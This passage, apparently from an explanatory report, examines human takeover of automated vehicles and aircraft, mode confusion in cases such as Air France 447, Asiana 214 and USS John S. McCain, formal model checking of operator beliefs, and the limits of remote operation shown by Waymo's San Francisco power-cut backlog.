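| 0.02 | The operator's input disengages the automation | Turns the wheel |

The software had several seconds of good sensor data but discarded the pedestrian's previous positions whenever it changed her classification, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its designers also had not allowed for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

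Uber built in the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over. If the situation was still dangerous, the car would brake as hard as its settings allowed, but only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound the alert and slow down gently.

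An earlier alert, given when the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, could have done little. It would have given the operator about half the average time for an urgent takeover. The car also could no longer stop in time under the software's maximum braking of 7 metres per second squared. From 44 miles per hour, it needed about 28 metres to stop, and at that speed it covered 28 metres in about 1.4 seconds.

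An attentive operator would have had more time to react, because she would not have needed to wait for the software. The NTSB concluded that such an operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen its severity. But this operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road.

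The operator's behaviour fits complacency better than a loss of vigilance. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted her that the automation was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. She could evidently handle a takeover when alerted, but her job was to notice when the car needed one and gave no alert.

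The investigators named her failure to monitor as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and lack of measures against complacency. The company could have reviewed video of its operators at work but rarely did. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one.

### Quick but wrong: Air France 447

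Drivers who respond quickly under pressure often respond worse. Christian Gold and colleagues found in 2013 that simulator drivers given 5 seconds to take over intervened sooner than those given 7, but checked their mirrors less and braked more. Zhang and colleagues cite other experiments in which having little time or a high mental workload led drivers to brake or steer quickly but hazardously. Researchers can judge the quality of a takeover by measuring how hard the driver brakes and swerves and how close the car comes to a collision.

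The crash of Air France flight 447 is an extreme case of a prompt takeover that went badly. On 1 June 2009, the aircraft was cruising on autopilot from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls, when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections. The pilot flying announced at once that he had the controls.

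The BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, used the flight recorders to time what followed. The pilot raised the nose and moved the controls rapidly from side to side. After 11 seconds his colleague said they had lost the speeds, and he later told him several times to descend. The pilot lowered the nose for a while, but the aircraft kept climbing and losing speed.

After 46 seconds, a continuous stall warning began. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the remedy is to lower the nose. The pilot applied full power and raised the nose. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then fell at around 10,000 feet a minute, with its nose still up. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected.

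The crew had more time than any driver in the takeover experiments, but they did not diagnose the problem. The airspeed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and about a minute after the disconnection all the displayed speeds agreed again. The BEA's *Accident on 1st June 2009 to the Airbus A330-203* (2012), a presentation of the final report, lists the crew's failure to connect the loss of airspeed readings with the right procedure as one link in the chain of events. Under that procedure, pilots fly by known combinations of nose angle and engine power until they have a reliable speed reading.

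The warnings made the situation harder to diagnose. The stall warning stopped after 54 seconds, although the stall had become worse, because the system treated its data as invalid at very low measured speeds. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the speeds became valid again and the warning came back. A pilot who judged his actions by the alarm would have concluded that lowering the nose, the correct action, was making things worse. The captain returned to the cockpit at about the moment the warning stopped, so he had to work out what was happening from misleading evidence without having seen how it began.

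At least part of the problem in this accident was that the co-pilots had not been prepared for such a takeover. All three pilots had practised a flight with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous training season, but the BEA found that the co-pilots had no training in that procedure, or in flying by hand, at high altitude. Pilots can only lose a skill they once had, so skill loss is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though it may also have contributed. In the previous six months, the pilot flying had logged 368 hours but only 18 take-offs and 16 landings, the parts of a flight that airline pilots most often fly by hand. The difficulty with diagnosis also fits what Casner and colleagues found in their simulator.

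### Would longer warnings or better alerts solve the problem?

There is a good case for longer warnings. Zhang and colleagues report figures from an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which found that drivers took over in an average of 1.14 seconds when given 3 seconds' warning, and 3.04 seconds when given 7. The drivers with 4 more seconds of warning took about 2 seconds longer to take over, so they had about 2 more seconds to spare. These averages come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough. Other reviews concluded that less than 7 seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver, and that 10 seconds seemed adequate. If a car's map shows where the permitted stretch of motorway ends, the car can give a minute's notice.

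For an obstacle, however, the length of the warning depends on how far ahead the car can detect it. The long-range radar on Uber's test car reached at most 180 metres, which a car travelling at 110 kilometres per hour covers in just under 6 seconds. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and radio warnings between cars, but neither would help when a load falls off the lorry in front.

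Longer warnings also do little for a driver who does not respond at all. Suppose that 1 driver in 200 in the first group of the illustration is asleep and ignores the alert. Extending the time budget from 10 to 15 seconds cuts the share of awake drivers who respond too late from 0.8 percent to less than 0.1 percent, but the 0.5 percent of drivers who are asleep still do not take over. To address those cases, the car needs to check that the driver is awake or reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

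Better alerts help mainly when the existing ones are poor. Drivers seem to take over much faster when alerted by sound or vibration than by a light alone, but beyond that the type of alert made little difference. Alerts that indicate the direction of the hazard did not shorten the average takeover time, though Zhang and colleagues note that these alerts might still help drivers respond well. They would rather see effort go into preparing and training drivers than into new kinds of alert. They also argue that drivers should not use handheld devices when an urgent takeover is possible.

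A more ambitious proposal is to predict when a handover will be needed. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, suggest that the car should simulate the likely results of its decisions in a simplified model of the road. If it finds a situation it could not handle reliably, it could choose another route or action, or alert the driver early and explain why. They proposed a simulator study to compare a plain beep with a beep plus an earlier request, a later explanation or both, but reported no results. The approach seems promising for roadworks and bad weather, but it can only predict dangers that the model can represent. It would probably have missed the pedestrian in Tempe, because the software there made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

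### Failures without a warning

A machine can give a useful warning only if it detects the problem, detects that it cannot handle it, and does both early enough for a person to act. When the airspeed readings failed on flight 447, the autopilot met the first two conditions but not the third. It could not predict that ice would block the probes, so the crew learned of the failure only when they received control. A burst tyre on the motorway would give a driver similarly little warning.

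In the Tempe crash, the software did not detect its own failure until 1.2 seconds before impact. It had detected an object but predicted a harmless path for it, so nothing triggered an alert. Researchers call this a silent failure. Changing the sound, wording or timing of alerts cannot help while the software detects no problem.

Designers can make some silent failures detectable by adding a separate system that checks the main one. Uber's car was a modified Volvo with a factory-fitted collision warning and emergency brake. Uber had arranged for both to switch off whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its own system active and the driver doing nothing. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation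 assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done less well.

After the crash, Uber changed the radar frequencies and kept Volvo's system on. According to Fortune, it also told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. If the company's estimate is right, the car would not have needed a takeover.

When neither the machine nor a second system detects a failure, only the person can. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) tested whether watching the road is enough to prevent a crash. Drivers on a test track supervised a highly reliable car, which then failed to react to a stationary car or a large bag in its path. No alert sounded. Of the 76 drivers, 21 hit the obstacle even though they were looking at it. Many had expected the car to handle it.

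## How do operators mistake what the machine is doing or who is in control?

The drivers who hit an obstacle while looking straight at it misunderstood what their car would do. Aviation psychologists have studied such errors since the early 1990s, because an airliner's autopilot has many states and pilots sometimes lose track of which one it is in.

A **mode** is a state of a machine that determines how it responds to an input. For example, a letter key on a keyboard produces a different character when caps lock is on. An autopilot may have one mode for climbing at a fixed rate and another for holding the current altitude.

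**Mode confusion** occurs when an operator is wrong about what the machine is doing or who is in control. It can lead to a **mode error**, an action that would be right in the mode the operator believes is active but is wrong in the actual one. An **automation surprise** occurs when an automated system behaves differently than its operator expects (Rushby, 2002, *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*).

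An operator can be wrong about a machine's mode before the machine does anything unexpected. Someone who doesn't notice that caps lock is on is confused before typing a password, makes the error with the first letter, and is surprised only when the computer rejects the password. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) illustrates this delay with a machine that has four modes and a user who knows of only three. The user is wrong about the machine's mode after the second input, but the machine does nothing unexpected until the fourth. During such a delay, a vehicle's operator may have no reason to suspect a problem.

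An operator can be wrong about which mode is active, what the active mode does, or who has control. The first mistake appears to have played a part in a 1992 crash near Strasbourg. The crew of an Airbus A320 could set their descent either as an angle or as a vertical speed. As Bredereke and Lankenau tell it, they wanted to descend at 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute, but the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, where "3.3" on the display meant 3,300 feet per minute. They could not see the ground because it was night and the weather was poor. The aircraft descended more than three times as fast as intended, and 87 people died.

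### What the mode does: Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul approached San Francisco in good weather. The runway's radio guidance for the descent was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent visually. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was still training on the 777, with an instructor beside him. The aircraft had an autothrottle, which adjusts engine thrust to hold a chosen speed.

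The NTSB's 2014 report describes how the autothrottle stopped controlling the aircraft's speed. The aircraft was too high, and the pilot selected a mode that takes it to an altitude the crew has set. The crew had already set a higher altitude in case they had to abandon the landing, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In that combination of modes, pulling the levers back put the autothrottle into "hold", in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control speed. The display showed the change, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed.

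At 500 feet the aircraft was close to its target speed of 137 knots, but the engines were still idling, and it slowed to about 103 knots. At about 200 feet the crew saw that they were low and slow, but they did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet. By then it was too late, and the aircraft struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

The pilot flying expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft from becoming too slow. This was a reasonable generalisation, because the 777's autothrottle could switch itself on to do that in many situations, but not in hold mode. He was therefore wrong about the active mode, and reading the word "hold" might not have corrected his belief about what the autothrottle would do.

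Mode confusion is only part of the explanation. The displays showed the falling speed, and the pilots could have caught the problem by monitoring it. The NTSB included the crew's inadequate monitoring, their late decision to climb away and the unintended loss of automatic speed control in its probable cause. It also listed the automation's complexity as a contributing factor and criticised Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training for describing the systems inadequately.

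### Who has control: USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the American destroyer *John S. McCain* was entering the busy Singapore Strait. The helmsman was controlling both steering and thrust. The captain saw that he was having trouble and ordered the crew to transfer control of thrust to a second sailor at the next console. The crew mistakenly transferred steering there too.

The helmsman found that his wheel had no effect and reported a loss of steering. The steering still worked, but control had moved to the other console, and the sailor there did not know he had it. The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right to keep the ship straight. The transfer returned the rudder to the centre, so the ship began to turn left.

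The captain ordered the ship to slow down. The second sailor reduced thrust on the left propeller only, because the controls for the two propellers were not linked. The right propeller kept driving for another 68 seconds and pushed the ship further to the left, into the path of the tanker *Alnic MC*. The ships collided about three minutes after the helmsman reported losing steering, and ten sailors died.

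In its 2019 report, the NTSB blamed the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. It also found that the design of the steering system contributed, because the steering was in a backup manual mode that let one station take control without the agreement of the crew at the station that had it. The Navy's own investigation found that several sailors on watch had come from a cruiser with a significantly different steering system and had not been trained enough on the destroyer's.

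Both consoles had human operators, but crews can make the same mistake with an autopilot. In October 2024, the New Zealand naval survey ship *Manawanui* ran onto a reef off Samoa and sank the next day. The official inquiry found that the crew had not realised the autopilot was on. When the ship did not respond to their commands, they thought its thrusters had failed. On both ships, the crew tried to solve a mechanical fault that did not exist because they had not realised who or what had control.

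When a human and a machine steer at the same time, the vehicle may follow neither's command, so the operator may not have the control they think they have. Many such systems use a weighted average of the two commands. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, points out that this can turn two safe commands into an unsafe one. Suppose the operator steers 20 degrees left to avoid an obstacle and the software steers 20 degrees right. With equal weights, the vehicle continues straight into the obstacle. Trautman proposes software that considers several possible routes for each party and looks for a safe pair of routes that agree, though he supports this mainly with theorems and thought experiments.

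### What makes confusion likely

Operators easily miss mode changes they did not ask for. Bredereke and Lankenau studied Rolland, a robotic wheelchair in Bremen that its user steers with a joystick. The software steers around obstacles. Users might not notice this, so they would hold the joystick in the same position and end up travelling in the wrong direction after the obstacle. The designers solved this by making the wheelchair return to its original heading.

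A control that has several effects can also cause confusion. Pulling back the thrust levers on Asiana 214 reduced thrust, as the pilot intended, but also stopped the autothrottle from controlling speed. In January 2015, the supply vessel *Red7 Alliance* sped up when it should have stopped and hit a lock gate in the Kiel Canal, because someone on the bridge used the thruster levers in a way that did not suit the mode the levers were in.

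Displays may show the active mode without making its consequences clear. The Strasbourg crew saw the number they expected, but whether it meant degrees or thousands of feet per minute depended on the mode.

Partial overrides are a particular problem in cars because driver assistance often combines separate functions. Tesla's Autopilot, for example, requires both cruise control and automatic steering to be on, according to the NTSB's (2021) preliminary report on a fatal crash near Spring, Texas. A driver who overrides one function may leave the other running. The car still seems to be driving itself, because the steering wheel moves or the speed stays constant, but the driver must now do part of the task.

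### Testing a design for confusion

Designers usually look for these problems by watching pilots or drivers in a simulator, but they can test only a small fraction of the possible sequences of events. Rushby describes a way to check them all in a simplified model. The analyst describes the machine as a state machine, which is a list of possible states and the events that move it from one to another, and describes what the operator believes as a second state machine. A computer then runs the two together and searches exhaustively for any sequence of events after which they do not match, a method called model checking.

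Rushby tried the method on an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions. One captain, flying a simulated MD-88, had to climb to 5,000 feet, so he armed the autopilot's altitude capture, which makes the aircraft stop climbing at the selected altitude. Shortly after 4,000 feet, the capture triggered, and the autopilot disarmed it and began to level off gradually. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This cancelled the levelling-off, and because the capture was disarmed, nothing was set to stop the climb at 5,000 feet.

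The only sign of this vulnerable state was that the letters "ALT" had disappeared from a small window. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." He levelled off at about 5,500 feet. His diagnosis was also wrong, because the altitude capture had armed and then disarmed itself.

To reproduce this, Rushby needed only two variables for the machine, the climb mode and whether the capture was armed. A third variable represented the pilot's belief about whether the aircraft would stop at the selected altitude. In this belief model, arming the capture keeps it in force until the aircraft arrives or the pilot cancels it. The machine and the belief agree if

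belief that the aircraft will stop = (capture armed OR aircraft levelling off).

The program tried the possible events in different orders until it found a sequence that broke this rule.

| Event | Autopilot's climb mode | Capture armed? | Pilot expects it to stop? | Will it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Fixed rate of climb | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms the capture | Fixed rate of climb | Yes | Yes | Yes |
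| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects a rate of climb | Fixed rate of climb | No | Yes | **No** |

The search took 0.24 seconds, and Rushby also used the program to test repairs. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer, who had found the original problem by examining a formal description by hand, suggested keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reached its target altitude. Rushby's program showed that this repair created a new mismatch. If the pilot set the autopilot to hold the current altitude, the capture would disarm while the pilot still thought it was armed. After Rushby corrected that, the program found another mismatch, in which the pilot could press the button to cancel the capture but the aircraft would level off anyway. After one more change, the program found no mismatch in any of the seven reachable states.

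Rushby says he does not know whether his model matched the real MD-88 autopilot, so the result demonstrates the method but does not establish that a repair would work on the aircraft. The model is also tiny, although engineers routinely use the same kind of search on computer hardware designs with tens of millions of states.

In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani and Heymann similarly pair each machine state with each state the user might have in mind, then look for pairs that the machine and the user's model can reach together. In an "error state", the user has the wrong mode in mind. In a "blocking state", the machine can change in a way the user's model leaves out. Their method also allows for events the user cannot observe, which change the machine's state but not the user's belief.

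Bredereke and Lankenau argue that the operator's model of the machine can leave some details open, as long as the machine does only what the model allows and everything the model requires. For example, a caller who dials a number does not know whether they will hear a ringing tone or a busy tone, but neither would surprise them.

### A worked example: pressing the accelerator

A hypothetical car has a motorway feature that steers, controls speed and brakes for obstacles. Pressing the brake pedal turns the whole feature off. Pressing the accelerator overrides the speed control, so the car keeps steering but will not brake until the driver releases the pedal. The driver thinks the accelerator just makes the car go faster and leaves everything else on, including the braking.

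The car has three states: off, fully on and partly overridden. The driver thinks it has only two, off and on, so there are six possible pairs of car state and driver belief. The car and the driver agree if the driver correctly predicts whether the car will brake for an obstacle. The search below starts with the feature off.

| Event | Car | Driver's belief | Driver expects it to brake? | Will it brake? |
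|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Off | Off | No | No |
| Driver switches the feature on | Fully on | On | Yes | Yes |
| Driver presses the accelerator | Partly overridden | On | Yes | **No** |
| Driver releases the accelerator | Fully on | On | Yes | Yes |

Pressing the brake from either of the last two states turns the feature off, and the driver knows that, so only three of the six pairs can occur. The search finds the dangerous one after two events. If nothing is in the way, the driver releases the pedal and the mismatch disappears without any sign. A driver who does this every day may become more confident in the wrong belief. If traffic has stopped ahead, the driver may discover the error only when the car doesn't slow down.

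The designers could add a warning that the car will not brake. If the driver notices and understands it, the belief model gains a third state and the mismatch disappears. They could instead let the car brake even when the driver is pressing the accelerator. This would make the driver's original belief true, but a false alarm could then stop a driver who was accelerating out of danger.

Rushby's treatment of displays only partly carries over to this example. He added a rule that let the pilot misremember whether the capture was armed, then added a light that showed its actual state. As long as the pilot checked the light before every action, the model contained no surprises after an action. He accepted that the pilot might be wrong at other times. In the car, however, the danger is that the driver does nothing. A driver waiting for the car to brake is not about to act and has no particular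 reason to check the display, so a test for supervising drivers has to look for disagreements at every moment.

### The crash in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove into a house in Katy, near Houston, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The road ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right, but the car went straight on. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), puts its speed at more than 70 miles per hour, on a road with a limit of 30.

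*Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the driver told police he had the self-driving software on. The NTSB found that he had engaged the software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which requires constant supervision, but had overridden it before the crash by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, because a driver can switch a system on and then override part of it. The preliminary report does not describe what the software was still controlling in the last seconds.

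This does not establish that mode confusion caused the crash. That would require evidence that the driver expected the car to slow down or turn while he was pressing the accelerator. He could also have pressed the wrong pedal or sped up deliberately. The Next Web reports in *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* that he told police he had passed out. If so, he had no belief about the car's mode at the time. The article also reports that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". These may suggest that he wanted the car to drive faster, but they cannot show why he pressed the pedal that evening.

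The NTSB says that all aspects of the crash are still under investigation. The Next Web went further than the agency when it summarized the preliminary report as saying that the driver, not the software, caused the crash. In *NTSB Confirms Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving Before Fatal Katy-Area Crash*, Covering Katy News reports that prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter and notes that the cause remains open. Bloomberg News reported in *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas* that the agency expected to take 12 to 24 months to determine the probable cause. The NTSB does not appear to have published any later findings by early October 2026.

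### Which remedies would help?

The most direct remedy is to have fewer modes. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who did much of the early research on mode errors, recommend reducing the number and complexity of modes where possible. But a machine with fewer modes may do less, so designers have to decide which functions are worth the extra risk. Some modes could be removed with little loss, but operators need others. The *McCain*'s crew, for instance, needed to be able to move steering to another console if the first one failed. It might be better there to require both stations to confirm a transfer, except in emergencies.

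Sometimes designers can keep a mode but make the machine behave as people expect. The wheelchair that returns to its original heading still takes over the steering, but the user no longer has to notice when it does. A similar change for Asiana 214 would be an autothrottle that prevents dangerously low speed in every mode. The NTSB recommended that Boeing develop and evaluate such a change for its wide-body aircraft. This seems more reliable than asking pilots to remember an exception, as long as the protection doesn't introduce new ones.

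Clearer displays help if the operator looks at them and understands what they mean. Instead of the mode name "Hold", for example, a display could show the consequence, "autothrottle not controlling speed". Sarter and Woods also recommend showing how upcoming conditions may change the mode, and using sound or touch so that operators don't have to rely only on sight. On the MD-88, a sound could have announced that the capture had disarmed, but a pilot who was already turning the wheel a tenth of a second later would have had no time to react.

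Training and explanations may correct wrong beliefs about what a mode does. Ricky Butler and colleagues at NASA proposed an extra display, used only in training, that would show pilots the automation's internal states as they change. An explanation given during operation must come before the consequences and be short enough to read while driving or landing. Even a good explanation will not help an operator who understands the mode but does not realise that it has changed.

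### The limits of the formal test

The analyst has to supply the test's model of what the operator believes. Suppose the analyst of the invented car assumes the driver knows that the accelerator disables automatic braking. The driver's model then has the same three states as the car and always agrees with it, so the same design that failed before now passes.

Rushby responds that designers can test plausible beliefs, such as those an operator might form from the manual, without knowing what any one person believes. In a later paper that Bredereke and Lankenau quote, he blames most known surprises on automation so badly designed that "no plausible mental model can represent it accurately". This is a good reason to use the test to find faults. If a belief from the owner's manual leads to a mismatch, the designers should fix the car or the manual, even if they do not know how many drivers hold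 that belief.

Passing the check is a weaker reason to trust a design. Bredereke and Lankenau say that extracting an individual's mental model is "notoriously difficult and expensive", because people learn, forget and concentrate on whatever part of their knowledge seems relevant. They also report Rozita Hourizi and Peter Johnson's objection that surprises involve more than overlooking a mode, since people tend to look for signs that confirm what they already believe. Rushby acknowledges that his method does not cover cases where operators have too much to attend to or struggle to recall the right model.

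Researchers have tried to fill some of these gaps by combining methods. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) pairs the exhaustive search with a simulation of pilots and aircraft over time. The search can cover every sequence in a small model, while the simulation can include details such as speed and altitude that would make the search too large.

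The test also works better for beliefs that fit easily into a list of states, such as whether a feature is on, off or partly overridden. It is harder to list states for whether the car will recognise a large bag in the road, because that depends on the sensors, the software and the bag. The drivers on the test track knew that the automation was on and still expected it to avoid the obstacle. A state-machine test would find that mistake only if the analyst had already included a state in which the automation was on and working normally but the car was about to hit an obstacle.

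## Does moving the operator to a remote control room solve the problem?

When a driverless taxi meets a situation it cannot handle by itself, it can stop and send a question to a remote operator. The operator does not have to stay watchful through hours of uneventful driving or grab the controls at motorway speed, both of which people do badly. But the operator sees the road only through cameras and a data link, and one operator usually serves many vehicles, so a single event can leave much of a fleet waiting for help.

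### Driving, supervising or advising

Besides driving or advising a vehicle remotely, people can supervise it, which means watching it continuously and stepping in when needed. Companies and reporters often use "remote operator" for all three jobs, which makes it hard to tell what a particular company's staff do.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about their remote staff. According to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which is openly critical of the industry, nearly all of them replied that their staff advise and do not drive. The clear exception is Tesla, whose staff may take control of a robotaxi and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo told the senator that it does not use remote driving, but Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) describes a borderline case in which some of its American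 staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour to get out of a traffic lane. Waymo says they have done this only in training.

Ship projects rely more on supervision. Kasimatis of DNV, a company that checks ships against technical rules, writes in *What IMO’s MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea* that the *Yara Birkeland* has operated under human supervision since 2022. A person who "supervises" or "assists" a ship may be on the bridge or on land, so neither the *Yara Birkeland* nor the *Estelle* ferry is good evidence yet that a control room ashore can replace a crew.

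### What the remote operator loses

A remote driver sees the road slightly late, and the driver's commands reach the car slightly late. If the total delay is 300 milliseconds, a car at 110 kilometres per hour travels about 9 metres before the driver's response can begin to take effect, not counting reaction time. At Tesla's limit of 10 miles per hour, it travels 1.3 metres. The low limit removes most of the danger from delay, but it also restricts remote driving to jobs such as clearing a blocked lane.

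Stefan Neumeier and colleagues measured the effect of delay in a driving-simulator experiment with 28 people, published in 2019. Driving got worse at a delay of about 300 milliseconds, but a varying delay did not consistently make it worse. Markey's office cites the experiment as a sign that such a delay can make remote driving dangerous. That inference is plausible, but simulator results on how well people steer don't establish how often they would crash.

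With longer delays, people change how they work. In the early 1960s, Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell had people operate a mechanical hand with delays of roughly one to three seconds. The operators learned to make a small movement, wait to see the result, and then make another. This works well enough with a mechanical hand, and perhaps with a stopped car in an empty lane, but not in moving traffic.

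The companies' figures for one-way delay vary widely. May Mobility gave a typical delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500. Nuro gave 200. Motional gave 300 milliseconds from the car to the operator and 80 back. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives medians of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for its staff abroad. Tesla, the company whose staff may drive remotely, gave Markey neither an average nor a worst case.

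Markey's office considers Waymo's overseas staff a particular risk, partly because of the longer delay. About half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The delay would be a serious concern for remote driving. But an adviser probably needs several seconds to look at a scene, understand it and choose an answer, so an extra tenth of a second each way changes little. The greater risk is that the scene changes during those seconds. Zoox says that its robotaxi would not act on advice that conflicts with what is in front of it, but this helps only if the car has perceived the change correctly.

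Some information never reaches the control room. A remote driver cannot feel a burst tyre and has to infer it from a drifting picture or a warning on a screen. A camera may not cover the space beside the rear wheel, and without microphones the driver cannot hear a siren. Mariners lose even more, because they judge a ship partly from its roll, its vibration and its response to the helm. Researchers on MUNIN, a European project on unmanned cargo ships that ended in 2015, planned for one operator on land to watch six ships, and tested the idea with mariners in a simulated control centre. They identified the loss of this feel for the ship as a problem, but in their trials they described it more than they measured it.

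### How many people does a fleet need?

The average number of operators who are busy at any moment is

*N* × *r* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of vehicles on the road, *r* is how often each one needs help, and *h* is how long the help takes.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has 800 vehicles and each needs one minute of help every two hours. On average, about 7 operators are busy (800 ÷ 120 ≈ 6.7). The company needs more than 7, because requests sometimes come in clumps. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, about four in five have to wait when 7 operators are on duty. With 12 operators, only about one in 20 has to wait, usually for a few seconds.

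If something affects the whole city and each vehicle needs help every ten minutes, the same calculation gives 800 × 1/10 × 1, or 80 busy operators.

| | Ordinary day | Shared disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Each vehicle needs help | Every 2 hours | Every 10 minutes |
| Requests per minute | 6.7 | 80 |
| Operators busy, if there are enough | About 7 | 80 |

Suppose a cautious company has 20 operators on duty, enough for three times its ordinary load. They can answer 20 requests a minute, but 80 arrive. If each vehicle stops until it gets an answer, about 380 vehicles are standing still after ten minutes. Because stopped vehicles send no new requests, the queue levels off at about 600 vehicles, three-quarters of the fleet. By then, each vehicle waits 29 minutes for an operator, who takes one minute to help it.

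On an ordinary day, a few people can serve hundreds of vehicles because the vehicles need help at different times. In a shared disturbance, many vehicles need help at once. A company could therefore have years of excellent response times and still learn very little about how its control room would cope with such a disturbance.

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43 vehicles. At that ratio, each vehicle could average 1.4 minutes of help an hour before every agent was constantly busy. The limit is somewhat higher in practice because the whole fleet is never on the road at once. Whether this leaves a comfortable margin depends on *r*, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles need help. They may have commercial reasons, but without that number outsiders can't do this calculation for a company's fleet.

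### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. In some cases, though, the car first sends a request for a person to confirm that it can go, and waits for the reply.

In Waymo's account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. The resulting backlog delayed the replies, and waiting cars added to the congestion. In a later filing to California's public utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said it noticed the first dark signals around noon and had no notable trouble with them for several hours. Requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and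 Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the other cases, people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion or erratic drivers. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, which cannot be right if only 829 were in the area. It probably counted stops as cars. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals is close to the number implied by Waymo's percentage.

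The most important similarity between the power cut and the invented example is that one event caused many cars to send the same request to the same people. Unlike the cars in the example, Waymo's could usually handle the situation themselves. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages. With a much larger fleet, the requests helped to block the streets.

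City dispatchers also had to wait to reach Waymo. They called its hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, and one ambulance lost 40 minutes.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who writes for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, asks whether a car waiting for remote help has reached a minimal risk condition. It is stationary, but a dark junction is a poor place to stop. He also noticed that some of the waiting robotaxis were blocking others, so someone may have had to free particular cars before the rest could move. A remote adviser who handles each car separately could easily miss that.

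Waymo could reduce the backlog in a future outage by having more people on call, answering each request faster or having the cars send fewer requests. It has mainly chosen the last option. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need less confirmation, and it gets an internal alert when requests about dead signals jump. This is probably sensible, because dozens of spare advisers would be idle on most days. But more cars will cross dark junctions without human confirmation, and the 7,000 crossings are only partial evidence that they can, since people had confirmed some of them.

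The new setting also helps only with power cuts. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the engineer Philip Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that robotaxi companies can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Her proposal would cover events that have no setting, but somebody would have to pay for staff who are rarely needed. An earthquake might well cut the data links too.

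### When nobody can reach the cars

Extra staff can't help if the link itself fails. The blocked San Francisco street of June 2022 seems to have been part of a larger failure at Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors then owned. WIRED's *Cruise’s Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022), which draws on internal company messages, reports that nearly 60 cars lost contact with a Cruise server over 90 minutes on the night of 28 June and became stuck around the city. As many as 20 of them caused a jam downtown.

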